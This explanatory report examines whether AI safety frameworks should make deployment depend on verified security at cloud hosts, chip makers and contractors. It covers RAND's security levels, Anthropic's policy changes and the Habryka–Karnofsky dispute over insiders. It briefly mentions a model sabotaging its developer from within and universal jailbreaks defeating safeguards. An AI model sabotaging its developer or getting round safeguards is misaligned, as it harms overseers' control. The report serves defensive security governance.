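# Should AI Safety Frameworks Make Deployment Depend on Audited Security at Cloud Hosts, Chip Vendors and Contractors?

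## Safety frameworks, model weights and the companies that hold them

A safety framework is a policy in which an AI developer, a company that trains models, states which dangerous abilities it tests for and what protections it will have in place once a model shows them. Anthropic published the first in September 2023. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, compares twelve frameworks, including those of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. Frameworks began as voluntary promises, but California now requires large developers to publish one. OpenAI (2026) has added a second document to show how its practices fit the California law and the European Union's code of practice.

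Eleven of the twelve frameworks include measures against theft of the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Those weights usually sit on servers owned by another company and built with chips designed by a third. This has led to a dispute over whether a framework should forbid a developer to deploy a model on third-party infrastructure until an outside party has verified its security.

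### What theft does to a safeguard

Safety frameworks set capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which a developer must strengthen its protections. A model crosses one of Anthropic's thresholds if it can significantly help people with a basic scientific education to obtain or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The developer tests each new model and applies the stronger protections if the model has crossed a threshold or if the developer cannot tell whether it has. For example, *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that Anthropic could not rule out the need for its third level of protection for Claude Opus 4, and so switched that level on as a precaution.

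The protections come in two kinds, which Anthropic (2023) separated in its first framework, modelled loosely on the biosafety levels for handling pathogens. Deployment measures address harm from people using the model, while containment measures, chiefly security, address harm from someone merely possessing it.

METR says that deployment safeguards work only while the weights are securely in the developer's possession. When a customer sends a request to a hosted model, one classifier (a smaller program that screens text) screens the request and another screens the answer. Other software later checks for patterns of misuse, and staff can close the account. The software runs alongside the model on machines the developer controls or supervises, so a thief who copies the weights gets the model without these safeguards. The copy retains the model's training to refuse harmful requests, but Anthropic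 concedes that further training probably makes such safeguards easy to remove. The developer also cannot patch or recall a stolen copy.

Model weights are also worth stealing because training a model costs far more than running it. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) cited training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, against less than half a cent to generate a thousand tokens (about 750 words) once the model exists. These are 2024 prices. To run a stolen model, a thief needs only computing power and the model's architecture, which it may be possible to infer from the weights. RAND counted at least one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its day had already leaked permanently.

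Frontier model weights are harder to steal because the files are so large. They run to terabytes, and Anthropic has begun to cap the rate at which data can leave the systems that hold them. Two terabytes take about four and a half hours to pass through a one-gigabit-per-second connection and about six months through a one-megabit-per-second one, so a low cap gives a security team more time to notice a theft. However, a cap protects only the connections where it is installed, and a copy on another company's servers can leave through that company's connections.

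### Who can touch a model

Before a developer starts training a model, a chip designer has already fixed what the processors can do, including whether they can encrypt their memory or prove which software they are running. A server maker has mounted the chips on boards, together with the small controllers that start and manage each machine. Neither company needs to see the model's weights, but a flaw or planted backdoor in their products could undermine every defence the developer adds. The developer also cannot fix these problems at a late stage. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) warns that hardware security features take years to develop and that customers must press for them while a chip is still being designed.

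During training, the weights are held and updated in the memory of thousands of processors in a data centre, and the system saves intermediate copies to storage there. The data-centre operator controls the building, the locks and the technicians who replace failed parts. The cloud provider controls the storage, the internal network, the administrator accounts and the software that divides physical machines among customers. One company may do both jobs, or the cloud provider may rent space in another company's building.

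Next the developer refines the model, often with the help of a data-labelling vendor whose workers write examples and rate answers. These workers normally use the model through an interface and don't need the weights, but they see how it behaves before release, and an attacker can steal their accounts on the developer's systems. RAND's list of attack routes includes "vendors with access to information" and distillation, in which an attacker uses a model's answers to train an imitation.

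Outside evaluators get access before release and sometimes keep it afterward. Most only need to query the model, but some get much deeper access. In 2026, a METR staff member spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems, at the company's invitation, and found several new vulnerabilities. Evaluators who run dangerous tests on their own machines also create a security problem, and OpenAI has promised its testing partners a set of recommended controls for such work.

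When a model is released, its weights are copied to more places. The developer may serve the model from rented machines, a cloud provider may sell access to it through its own service, and an inference provider, a firm that runs models for others, may hold another copy. RAND also considered the case of a separate organisation running the model on its own premises. Each new location needs a full or nearly full copy of the weights, so a thief would have to breach only one of them.

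The seven kinds of company pose different problems. Cloud providers, data-centre operators and inference providers hold the weights. Chip designers and server makers determine how well anyone can protect the weights, while labelling vendors and evaluators have accounts that an intruder might use to reach them. A single rule for "third parties" would impose the same requirements on a labelling vendor as on a data-centre operator.

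### RAND's five security levels

How secure a host should be depends on which attackers it needs to stop. Most of the debate now uses terms from RAND's 2024 report. RAND interviewed 32 experts, listed 38 ways of stealing weights, and scored how feasible each was for five classes of attacker. It then defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5, by the attacker each should stop. Each level keeps all the defences from the levels below and adds defences against the attacks that first become realistic with its class of attacker. The right-hand column of the table below lists the measures that affect outside companies.

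| Level | Attacker the system should stop | Measures that concern suppliers and hosts |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and skilled hackers' untargeted attacks | Use of cloud providers' data centres; a check on the reputation of software |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic, moderate-effort attempts | Review of vendors' and suppliers' security |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, terrorist organisations, industrial spies and insiders | Supply-chain security in line with the developer's own |
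| SL4 | Most standard operations of leading state-backed groups, of a kind top nations can mount over 100 times a year | Confidential computing where available; FedRAMP High; audits of hardware source code |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations of the most capable states | Hardware and software made in-house or by an extremely reliable source |

Confidential computing uses hardware features intended to keep data encrypted and isolated, even from the server's operator. FedRAMP is the US government programme that assesses cloud services for federal use, and High is its strictest tier.

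The scale does not cover insiders, meaning people with authorised access to a system, until SL3. RAND warned that they are among the biggest risks to a system at SL2. Whether a cloud provider's technicians count as a developer's insiders can therefore decide whether an arrangement reaches SL3. Strength in one place also does not make up for weakness elsewhere. RAND's example is an otherwise well-defended system with a second, less secure copy of the weights. On that reasoning, a developer with SL4 defences on its own systems and a copy of the weights on an SL2 host has SL2 security against theft.

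The scale is an imperfect measure. RAND wrote its benchmarks for developers to apply to themselves and said they were neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime. Its experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the higher levels. Some thought SL3 measures would keep out any attacker, while others doubted that any system could seriously hinder a priority operation by a top state. Nevo also expects, in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, that AI models will strengthen less-resourced adversaries. If so, controls that stopped a crime syndicate in 2024 may no longer do so.

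Several groups have refined the scale, though nobody has replaced it. Thiergart and colleagues' draft standard covers only the top level, SL5, and adds to NIST SP 800-53, the US government's main catalogue of security controls. They describe the SL5 attacker as equivalent to 1,000 experts working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion, and they would have developers pass security requirements down to their suppliers' subcontractors. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, built a parallel five-level scale for research know-how, which a person can pass on in conversation. Developers use the original levels too. Google DeepMind's framework recommends security levels in line with RAND's, and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) says the industry would need roughly SL4 for models that can stand in for scarce weapons experts.

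Practice lags some way behind. In a May 2025 talk, *Security*, a co-lead of the SL5 Task Force, the group behind the draft standard, guessed that most leading developers were finishing SL2 and approaching SL3. This is one informed person's estimate and is now a year and a half old. The task force's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* says that current best practice does not reach SL5.

### How a cloud provider and its customer divide the work

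Cloud companies split security duties with their customers under what they call shared responsibility. The provider secures the buildings, the physical machines, the network between them and the software that separates customers' work. The customer secures its accounts and passwords, encryption keys, code, and the settings that control who can open which data. The division depends on the service. A developer that rents bare machines keeps most of the duties, whereas one that lets a cloud provider sell access to its model relies on the provider to secure much of the software that loads and runs the weights.

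Either the developer or its cloud provider can lose the model weights. In 2025, Anthropic planned for attacks on its cloud providers and, separately, for misconfigured cloud resources. A developer can find and fix a misconfiguration itself, but it cannot examine the provider's administrator accounts or repair the provider's isolation software, so even a thorough audit of the developer does not cover them.

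Encryption only partly protects model weights on another company's machines. A customer can encrypt stored weights under a key it controls, but an ordinary processor has to decrypt them to compute with them, and whoever controls the machine can then read its memory.

### Five kinds of evidence

A developer can use five kinds of evidence to assess security at its suppliers. The easiest to obtain is the supplier's own statement. Amazon, which is both a developer and a host, describes in its framework how it isolates its servers and encrypts model data on them. The people who write such statements know the systems better than any outsider, but they also have a commercial reason to make them sound secure.

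A certificate records an outside assessor's finding that a provider meets a fixed list of controls. Anthropic holds several, including SOC 2 Type 2 and ISO 27001, two common ones for information security. The assessor is independent, but the list was written for customers in general and may have little bearing on a state-backed attempt to steal one very large file, such as a model's weights.

The developer, or someone it appoints, can examine the supplier's systems and records to check how its own model weights are protected, and can ask which employees could access them. To do this, the developer needs a contract clause that gives it the right to audit, and inspectors who can understand what they find.

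Adversarial tests check security by having hired attackers try to break in, rather than by asking questions. RAND's SL3 benchmark includes a test by an elite external team with substantial funding, access to the design and code, and a brief that includes insider threats. A successful break-in proves there is a weakness, but a failed attempt proves much less, since a real attacker may have more money and time.

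The fifth kind is remote attestation, in which a chip signs a statement of what hardware and software is running, and a distant customer checks the signature. This can be repeated every time the model loads, whereas an inspection shows only conditions on the day of the visit. But attestation covers only what the chip can measure, and Thiergart and colleagues note that commercial makers of such chips leave physical attacks out of their threat models.

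Regulators in other industries tend to combine several of these. In *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) studied seven American security regimes in fields such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care, then sketched three for AI developers. The most demanding would include audits, in-person inspections and penetration tests by government teams, and they expect it to achieve high security at a heavy cost to industry. They rate an industry-run certification scheme, with self-assessment and a third-party audit, only "medium-low" on security. These are judgements about hypothetical regimes, which would cover developers rather than hosts.

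### Four strengths of tie

How much this evidence matters depends on the consequences the framework attaches to it. The weakest is disclosure, where the developer tells the public how it protects its models, including on other companies' machines, and nothing further follows. Anthropic's Risk Reports, which it publishes every three to six months, make such disclosures about its security measures in general.

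If a documented argument is required, the developer must also argue in writing that the weights are safe where they are held. Anthropic's May 2025 framework, for example, required the company to document how its models would meet the security standard even in a partner's environment with different safeguards. Writing out the argument exposes gaps, but the developer still judges its own reasoning.

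A contract can oblige a supplier to meet security requirements. Anthropic reported in 2025 that third-party partners "must implement equivalent security controls", including multi-factor authentication, audit logs, penetration tests and protections against insiders. A supplier that breaches the contract risks being sued for damages or losing a customer. But outsiders seldom see the contract, and the supplier may receive the weights before anyone has checked that it complies.

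A deployment condition forbids a developer from deploying a model on given third-party infrastructure until an outside party has verified that infrastructure's security, so the check happens before the host receives the weights. Conditions for stopping a deployment are already common, appearing in nine of the twelve frameworks that METR compared. Disclosure, a documented argument or a contractual requirement still lets a developer that knows little about its host go ahead, whereas a deployment condition makes it wait for the evidence.

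How strongly a framework ties deployment to a supplier's security can vary separately from the quality of the evidence for that security. A supplier's own statement could never satisfy a deployment condition, and an inspection by the developer's own staff probably shouldn't satisfy one either, since the developer wants the deployment to proceed. But a condition that accepts any general-purpose certificate might protect the weights less well than a contract that lets a skilled team try to break into the host every year.

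## What frameworks and laws now require of third-party infrastructure

In May 2025 Anthropic's framework had a clause on other companies' servers that was almost a condition for deployment. The current version has no such clause, and the AI laws of the European Union, California and New York let developers choose their host.

### Anthropic's clause of May 2025

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) included an ASL-3 Security Standard, which required the company to protect model weights against most non-state attackers. Before it could say that a model met the standard, the company had to show that it had mapped the threats, put suitable controls in place and planned audits. It also had to document how its models would meet those criteria in a partner's environment. The matching standard against misuse by customers included the same documentation requirement.

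Read literally, the clause applied the audit criterion to the host as well. Anthropic expected its audits to include independent validation of its threat model, a sample check of whether its controls worked, and tests by well-known expert attackers. Anthropic would have had to explain how a partner's data centre also met those expectations.

If Anthropic could not show that it met the standard, it had to restrict deployment and further scaling, and if interim measures also fell short, it had to delete the weights. In principle, weak security at a host could therefore have delayed a model. But Anthropic itself wrote the document arguing that it met the standard. Its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of the policy, decided whether the argument was good enough. They then told the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that can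 appoint directors. The policy did not require anyone outside the company to inspect the host.

Anthropic's standard also excluded some of the attackers a host might face, including state programmes that target Anthropic specifically and about ten non-state groups with similar resources. Version 2.2 excluded sophisticated insiders as well, though people disagree about whether a cloud provider's staff count as insiders.

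Anthropic's more detailed plans mostly concerned its own premises and accounts. In October 2024 it published a non-binding list of the controls it intended to use for ASL-3. It planned to buy employees' computers from vetted manufacturers as part of hardware procurement, look for its own configuration mistakes as part of cloud security, and sweep premises for intruders and surveillance devices as part of physical security. None of these plans covered the servers a cloud provider buys or the technicians it employs. Anthropic did promise security reviews of vendors and suppliers for models below the ASL-3 threshold.

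### A strong argument in place of the clause

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on July 8, and Anthropic's policy page, updated on December 2, lists no later version. The policy no longer includes the clause on third-party environments. Anthropic now recommends that developers "make a strong argument" that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by stealing model weights. This recommendation applies to developers whose models can help people with basic training make chemical or biological weapons.

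A careful argument of this kind would still cover hosts, but critics can no longer cite a sentence that requires Anthropic to cover them. The only supplier measure listed at this threshold is "centralized controls on third-party applications and software updates". Contractors appear only at the threshold for automated AI research, where Anthropic recommends controls that would stop employees, including the chief executive, and contractors from getting around a company's internal rules on use.

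The new wording is also less binding. The strong argument appears among recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it cannot commit to following alone. In a separate column for its own plans, Anthropic promises to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections. It expects to keep meeting the industry recommendation for the lower weapons threshold but does not guarantee it.

The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objected that Anthropic promises a good argument and then decides for itself what counts as one. That is fair, but it was largely true of version 2.2 as well, since the same two executives made the decision. The bigger change is that they no longer have a list of criteria to compare the evidence with. Under version 2.2, a security gap at a host would have appeared as an unmet item on that list. Anthropic now considers such lists too rigid for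 future models and specifies only what the argument must establish.

The automatic stop has mostly gone too. Anthropic commits to delaying a model in two situations, both of which concern "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross its threshold for automated AI research:

- Anthropic has a clear lead. It will then require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and will delay until it has one or loses the lead.
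- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong argument. It will then delay until it matches their overall level of protection.

In either case, a badly defended host could still hold up a release. Anthropic can also pause at other times. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported on November 30 that the company had stopped the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. But the company can end a voluntary pause when it chooses, whether or not anyone has checked its hosts.

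Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer still reviews major contracts for consistency with the policy, a duty that predates version 3. Version 2.2 described these contracts as "i.e., deployment partnerships". The policy now says "e.g., deployment partnerships", which makes partnerships only one example, so a data-centre lease or a large order for chips could also qualify. This review is the natural place to insist on security terms, and Anthropic reported in 2025 that it required equivalent controls of its partners. But the policy no longer mentions partners' environments, and it does not require the officer to publish the review's findings.

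### What an outsider can learn about a host

Most of what the public learns about Anthropic's security comes from its Risk Reports. Each report must describe the security measures that protect every model it covers and discuss how well they work. If Anthropic's practice later departs from the description, the company must either correct the practice or report any noteworthy change. With respect to hosts, this is only a disclosure requirement, and Anthropic can withhold much of the information.

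Anthropic may redact a Risk Report to protect intellectual property, public safety or personal privacy, or to comply with legal obligations, which it says include "contractual obligations with third parties". A host could therefore use a confidentiality clause to keep its own weaknesses out of the public version. Anthropic must disclose that each redaction exists and aims to give a brief reason, though it warns that the reason will often be very general. Readers may therefore learn that information about a supplier is missing, but not which supplier or what the problem was.

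Anthropic's public account of its model-weight security is short. Its February *Risk Report* (2026) is more than a hundred pages long, and the appendix on weight security takes up about two of them, with an overview and a list of notable controls. Anthropic redacted the entire preceding appendix, including its title. The August *Risk Report* (2026) explains changes to the redaction rules and lists weight security among the measures that block harmful actions by models used inside the company.

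External reviewers see more than the public does. Anthropic may withhold information from them only when it must to obey legal prohibitions or preserve its legal rights, and it expects the second reason to be uncommon. A strict confidentiality clause with a host might fall under one of these exceptions. Reviewers publish their findings, including whether the report contained enough information to assess the risks and whether they agreed with the redactions.

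This is still a review of what Anthropic has written about its hosts. Reviewers receive the report and can put questions to Anthropic, but the policy doesn't give them access to a cloud provider's data centre or the right to question its staff. Anthropic selects them for their experience in testing models for dangerous abilities and tendencies, which is little help in finding a flaw in a cloud provider's isolation software. Anthropic can divide a report among reviewers by subject, so it could send the security sections to a specialist, but it doesn't have to.

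Review is compulsory only when a Risk Report covers a highly capable model and is redacted so heavily that an outside reader could not judge its conclusions. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can also ask for a review at any time.

It is unclear whether Anthropic has reached the first of those triggers. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares two of the company's statements. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated November 9, Anthropic said it was uncertain but did not consider that model to have met the threshold for automated AI research. On November 10, it told investors in an amended prospectus that it had met the threshold, judging by the future models it expects and its overall rate of progress. Zinner notes that both statements can be true. But the review rule depends on a conclusion about a particular model, so Anthropic could argue that its statement to investors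 does not yet oblige it to call in a reviewer.

At least 200 Anthropic employees receive the unredacted report, and staff can report suspected breaches of the policy anonymously. About once a year, an outside firm checks whether Anthropic followed its own procedures, but not whether the results were good. Anthropic has also begun to work with embedded evaluators, independent testers whose access *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes as like an employee's. Such an evaluator might be able to read a hosting contract and ask how Anthropic enforces it, but would need the host's consent to check the host's own systems.

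### The roadmap's security goals

Anthropic sets out its plans for improving security in a separate document, the Frontier Safety Roadmap. On October 19, 2026, it added data-centre physical security and platform security to a goal called "Leveling up across the board", with a target date of July 1, 2027. Anthropic said both matter more as it builds its own data centres and uses more "bare-metal" machines, on which the customer is responsible for most of the security.

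That explanation suggests the new goals cover work Anthropic is taking over from hosts, rather than checks on the hosts it continues to use. The goals should still reduce Anthropic's dependence on other companies' security, but it aims to achieve only "a strong majority" of the improvements on its list. It publishes the roadmap with redactions and describes the roadmap's goals as public targets rather than hard commitments, so missing one would not stop a deployment.

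One idea in the roadmap, a study of whether Anthropic could use confidential computing throughout a model's development, would have dealt with hosts more directly. According to Anthropic's *Previous goals*, the study was a candidate research project in February 2026, but the company started with two others instead. One was a small prototype of a working environment under extreme security. The team mostly measured how much such an environment would reduce productivity and left physical security controls for later. In May Anthropic doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one or two years, but by October it planned to run some inference systems in isolated environments "in the near future".

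The other project was a way to check that a model's answers come from a particular set of weights. Anthropic has a prototype running on live traffic, and the signing system built for it has detected one harmless fault. A check like this could detect that someone had altered or replaced a model on a remote server, but not that someone had copied the weights, because the original would still give the same answers.

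### Other developers, some of which are hosts

Other leading developers' frameworks concentrate on the developer's own security. The table gives what each promised for its model weights in 2025.

| Developer | Protection for model weights |
|---|---|
| OpenAI (April 2025) | Security controls for models with "High" capability, which outside auditors regularly check |
| Google DeepMind (September 2025) | Recommended security levels that rise with a model's capabilities |
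| Microsoft (February 2025) | Protection of high-risk models against most cybercrime groups and insiders |
| Amazon (February 2025) | Isolation and encryption on Amazon's own servers |
| Meta (February 2025) | Measures against theft of the most dangerous models, as far as feasible and commercially practicable |
| xAI (August 2025) | Enough security to stop a motivated non-state attacker |

OpenAI's promise to use outside auditors comes closest to independent verification, but those auditors examine OpenAI's own controls. Google DeepMind's security levels could in principle apply wherever the weights are, but they are recommendations, and Google mostly runs its models on its own machines. For third-party infrastructure, none of these companies promises anything stronger than a documented argument, and Amazon, Meta and xAI promise something closer to disclosure.

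In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI has since introduced safety cases, which are evidence-based arguments that a system is safe. It also required a review before a model moves from research to staff use and another before release. A safety case for a model on rented servers ought to cover the host, and OpenAI can use the reviews to hold back a model if its safety case doesn't.

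Google, Amazon and Microsoft all supply computing power to both Anthropic and OpenAI. Anthropic (2026) announced that it would expand its use of TPUs, the AI chips Google designs, and called this its largest computing commitment so far. Converge Digest lists Amazon's Trainium chips, Nvidia processors, smaller cloud companies and capacity leased from a competitor among Anthropic's other sources. This arrangement spreads Anthropic's model weights, its main asset, across several companies' systems and makes Anthropic rely on competitors to guard them.

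A host's safety framework is little help to a rival developer that stores its models there. Google DeepMind's framework covers Google's models, so a copy of Claude on Google's servers gets whatever protection Google's general security and its contract with Anthropic provide. A customer cannot learn from Google DeepMind's recommendations for Gemini whether Google's machines meet SL3 or SL4 for the customer's own weights.

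To ease the problem of rival hosts, Anthropic proposes in its recommendations for models that automate AI research that companies bound by a credible industry-wide safety regime would not have to treat one another as threats to their weights. If Google and Anthropic were both bound by such a regime, Anthropic would have less reason to worry about Google stealing Claude, but just as much reason to worry about somebody else breaking into Google.

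### What the law requires

The European Union comes closest to regulating the facilities that hold model weights. Its AI Act requires companies that provide general-purpose models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones, to ensure adequate cybersecurity for the models and their physical infrastructure. The Act makes no exception for infrastructure that someone else owns.

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI (2025) gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply. Signatories must set a security goal that names the attackers they mean to stop, including outsiders who do not work for a state and insiders. They then adopt a list of measures or others that achieve the same ends. The measures that matter most for outside companies are these:

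- a register of every device and location where weights are stored
- encryption of weights in storage and in transit
- confidential computing, where appropriate
- restricted access to data centres, with regular inspections for unauthorised people and devices
- background checks on employees and contractors who could reach the weights
- security reviews by independent outsiders, where the risk calls for them

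A developer on rented servers cannot restrict access to the building or search it for unfamiliar devices. It has to get the host to do so by contract, or find a substitute that works as well. The Code therefore puts some pressure on hosts through their customers. Signatories must also explain to the EU's AI Office how their measures meet the goal, and a written explanation to a regulator is a stronger check than a company's own executives can provide. But the Code does not require an outside party to verify the host before the weights arrive, so it does not make deployment depend on audited security.

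Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed the Code, and xAI signed only its chapter on safety and security. Meta declined to sign, so Meta has to show by other means that it complies with the Act.

Another European law, the NIS2 directive (2022), applies directly to hosts. It requires cloud and data-centre companies to manage cybersecurity risks, including those from their suppliers. It covers their services in general and sets no special standard for model weights.

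California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large AI developers (those with annual revenue above $500 million) to publish and follow a framework. The framework must describe, among other things, how they secure unreleased model weights against "unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or external parties". The law sets no minimum level of security and doesn't mention hosts. The requirement presumably covers the weights of models that customers can use but not download, though the law doesn't define "unreleased".

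By itself this is a disclosure rule. But the state can seek up to $1 million for each violation if a large developer breaks its own published framework, so a deployment condition written into that framework would become a legal duty. A condition that appeared only in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy might not have the same legal force, because Anthropic calls that policy voluntary and deals with SB 53 in a separate compliance framework.

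New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. The version legislators passed in June 2025 required large developers to describe reasonable technical, administrative and physical protections for models "within the large developer's control". A developer could have argued that a cloud provider's building was outside its control. The governor signed the bill that December after agreeing on amendments that brought it close to California's law, so it too mainly requires disclosure from developers.

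California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, included rules for companies that run large computing clusters. They would have had to identify customers who bought enough computing power to train a very large model, so that the authorities could find out who was training such models. The bill would not have required the companies to prove to their customers that the weights were secure.

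The main federal development is a voluntary accord. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reported in September that six AI firms had agreed with the White House on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* lists Google, Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and the chip designer Nvidia at the meeting, and reports that the White House is considering making the accord legally binding. Binding audits of these firms would not automatically cover the services that Google or Nvidia sells to other developers.

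Anthropic has asked for stricter law than this. It says its Advanced AI Framework, a set of policy proposals from June 2026, meets an earlier goal of designing rules that tighten as risks grow. When it set that goal, Anthropic favoured transparency and basic oversight for the models of the time, then more rigorous outside testing, stronger incident reporting and deeper government oversight. For the most advanced systems, it suggested rules like those for nuclear energy or finance. Nuclear regulators inspect sites directly, so a similar law could let regulators inspect a host's data centre without waiting for a developer to negotiate access.

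In November, Amodei listed five principles for legislation, including testing and auditing, and embedded evaluators. Anthropic plans to publish a proposal by December 15 on how governments can support such evaluators, including what access they need. If that access covered only the developer's own systems, the evaluators would still have to trust a host's security without checking it.

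## The dispute over Claude's weights in Amazon, Google and Microsoft data centres

Outside critics have publicly questioned whether Anthropic keeps its security promise when other companies host Claude, but they relied on published documents because they could not inspect the data centres. In *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* (November 2025), Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, argued that Anthropic had probably broken its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) by running Claude on other companies' servers. Zach Stein-Perlman had raised the issue in a public comment more than two months earlier. Habryka sent Anthropic a similar text a month or two before he published his post, which appeared on the day Anthropic announced that Microsoft would also host Claude. Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, and Holden Karnofsky,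 another Anthropic employee, replied to him publicly.

### Habryka's argument

Habryka tested version 2.2 of the policy, the one in force at the time. His argument runs as follows:

1. The ASL-3 Security Standard lists "corporate espionage teams" among the attackers that Anthropic must be highly protected against, and it makes no exception for teams at Anthropic's own hosts.
2. Claude's weights run in many ordinary Amazon, Google and Microsoft data centres.
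3. A senior executive at one of these companies could order staff to give an espionage team physical access to the machines.
4. A competent team with that access could probably extract the weights.
5. Anthropic is therefore probably not protected against an attacker it promised to resist.

In the second step, Habryka noted that Amazon and Google offered Claude in many of their cloud regions. He inferred that copies of the weights were in many of their buildings, without the extra precautions of high-security government clouds. Neither Anthropic employee disputed this.

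For the third step, he suggested that a host's staff could alter the access logs or quietly redirect a new copy of the model to a different machine. He doubted that Anthropic had its own cameras or tamper-proof logs in these buildings. Even if it did, it would have to trust the host about where the machines were and what the cameras covered.

Anthropic has controls against a lone thief. It reported in May 2025 that an employee who needs the weights must use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval. Its partners' equivalent controls had to include code review by several people and approval of access. But these controls work less well against an executive who can give orders to both the person asking and the person approving.

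The fourth step depends on how well servers resist someone who can open them up. Habryka cited a paper in which Anthropic set out what data centres would need for confidential computing, and he took its recommendations as a sign that Anthropic's hosts did not yet follow them. One commenter replied that Amazon designs its Nitro servers so that no employee can reach customers' data, and that the security firm NCC Group had reviewed the design and found no gaps. Habryka answered that attackers with unlimited access to hardware have a long record of success.

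Clinton disputed the conclusion. He said that Anthropic applies its ASL-3 protections everywhere it deploys models, including the cloud, and that it had made no exceptions for the hosts Habryka named. He could not discuss particular partners. Habryka asked whether this meant that no host could extract the weights even if its senior executives wanted to, and agreed that Anthropic would be keeping its promise if so. By Habryka's account, Clinton replied briefly that a May 2025 policy change addressed the concern.

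Clinton's two answers are compatible, but the second weakens the first considerably. A company can apply the same standard everywhere without promising anything about people the standard doesn't cover.

### The change of May 2025

Anthropic amended a footnote about insiders on May 14, 2025, eight days before it released Claude Opus 4, its first model under ASL-3 protections. Before then, Anthropic had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from the standard. The new footnote excluded every insider working for a state and every "sophisticated" insider.

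Anthropic defined a sophisticated insider as one who has persistent access to "systems that process model weights" or can request temporary access. It classed insiders without such access as "basic", and still had to guard against them.

Anthropic called this a minor revision and gave a reason for each of the two thresholds that required ASL-3 security. The weapons threshold concerned large numbers of people getting access to an unguarded model. Anthropic thought this was more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak, a prompting method that reliably defeats a model's safeguards, than through theft, and that the few employees able to steal the weights made little difference to the risk. At the lower threshold for automated AI research, it considered the main danger to be a model sabotaging the company from within, which doesn't require theft.

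Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, objected about a week later that the excluded group might not be small. Anthropic had not explained which systems process weights, and a large share of its technical staff might have access to such a system. He also thought the exclusion undermined the rest of the standard. Criminal groups often break in by taking over an employee's account, so he doubted that a company could be highly protected against them if it could not stop the employee.

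Greenblatt rejected Anthropic's reasons too. He argued that thieves who wanted a model for its commercial value might let it spread widely, and that a less careful developer could use a stolen model to speed up its own research. The timing made him suspect that Anthropic had not met the old standard when it decided to protect Opus 4 under ASL-3, although he listed several ways it might have complied. He did not think somewhat weaker security was very dangerous with the models of that time, and he said other companies' security commitments were worse.

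Greenblatt was writing about Anthropic's own employees, but his point about stolen accounts applies equally to hosts. Even if no Google engineer would ever steal Claude's weights, a criminal who took over an engineer's account could try, and the standard did cover criminals.

### Who counts as an insider

Karnofsky told Habryka that theft by a host's executives was out of scope because of the May change. His claim is correct only if people who work for a host can be Anthropic's insiders. He cited a definition from CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency. CISA's *Insider Threat Mitigation* describes an insider as anyone who has or had authorised access to an organisation's resources, or knowledge of them. A technician at a host could fit that description if the weights are Anthropic's resource and Anthropic has agreed to the technician's access.

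Karnofsky also thought the category was a natural one. People with authorised access are hard to defend against for much the same reasons no matter who employs them, and a company already has its own motives to vet them and limit their number.

The text of version 2.2 mostly supports Habryka. Anthropic attached the footnote to the words "internal employees" in its list of attackers, and its explanation of the change mentions only employees. It covered partners' environments under a separate criterion. In its lower security standard, ASL-2, it put suppliers under a different heading from its insider-risk programme, which is under "Workforce".

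On the other side, the footnote defines sophisticated insiders by their access and does not mention their employer. RAND's 2024 report, which Anthropic used as guidance, gives company employees as an example of insiders, which leaves room for others. But a commenter noted that RAND hardly ever mentions anyone else in that role.

Habryka said he had discussed the question with five to fifteen people, many with some background in security, and was confident that Karnofsky's reading was unusual. He put the chance that a neutral judge would side with him at 75%. An informal poll by one party to a dispute is weak evidence, but this one agrees with the text. Karnofsky was not persuaded, though he said he was not confident either.

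The two also disagreed about how many people the exclusion covered. Habryka estimated that Karnofsky's definition covered 2,000 to 3,000 people. He and the readers he had asked had assumed 50 to 100. Karnofsky replied that most of the people covered would be inside Anthropic, and that he did not believe thousands of people at its partners had authorised access to the weights. Habryka pointed out that the footnote refers to access to the systems, and far more people can reach a server than have permission to open the files on it. Karnofsky then said he had meant authorised access to the weights themselves, and that even after asking around he was not sure why the footnote was worded differently.

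By this point the discussion had produced three readings, with very different consequences for a host.

| Who is a "sophisticated insider" | People at a host whom the standard leaves out | People at a host whom Anthropic must still resist |
|---|---|---|
| Only Anthropic's own staff (Habryka) | Nobody | Everyone, including an espionage team with an executive's backing |
| Anyone who can get access to systems that process weights (the footnote, read literally) | Technicians, administrators and managers who can reach the servers | Staff who cannot reach the servers |
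| Anyone with authorised access to the weights (Karnofsky, after clarifying) | Probably few people | Staff who can reach the servers but may not open the weights |

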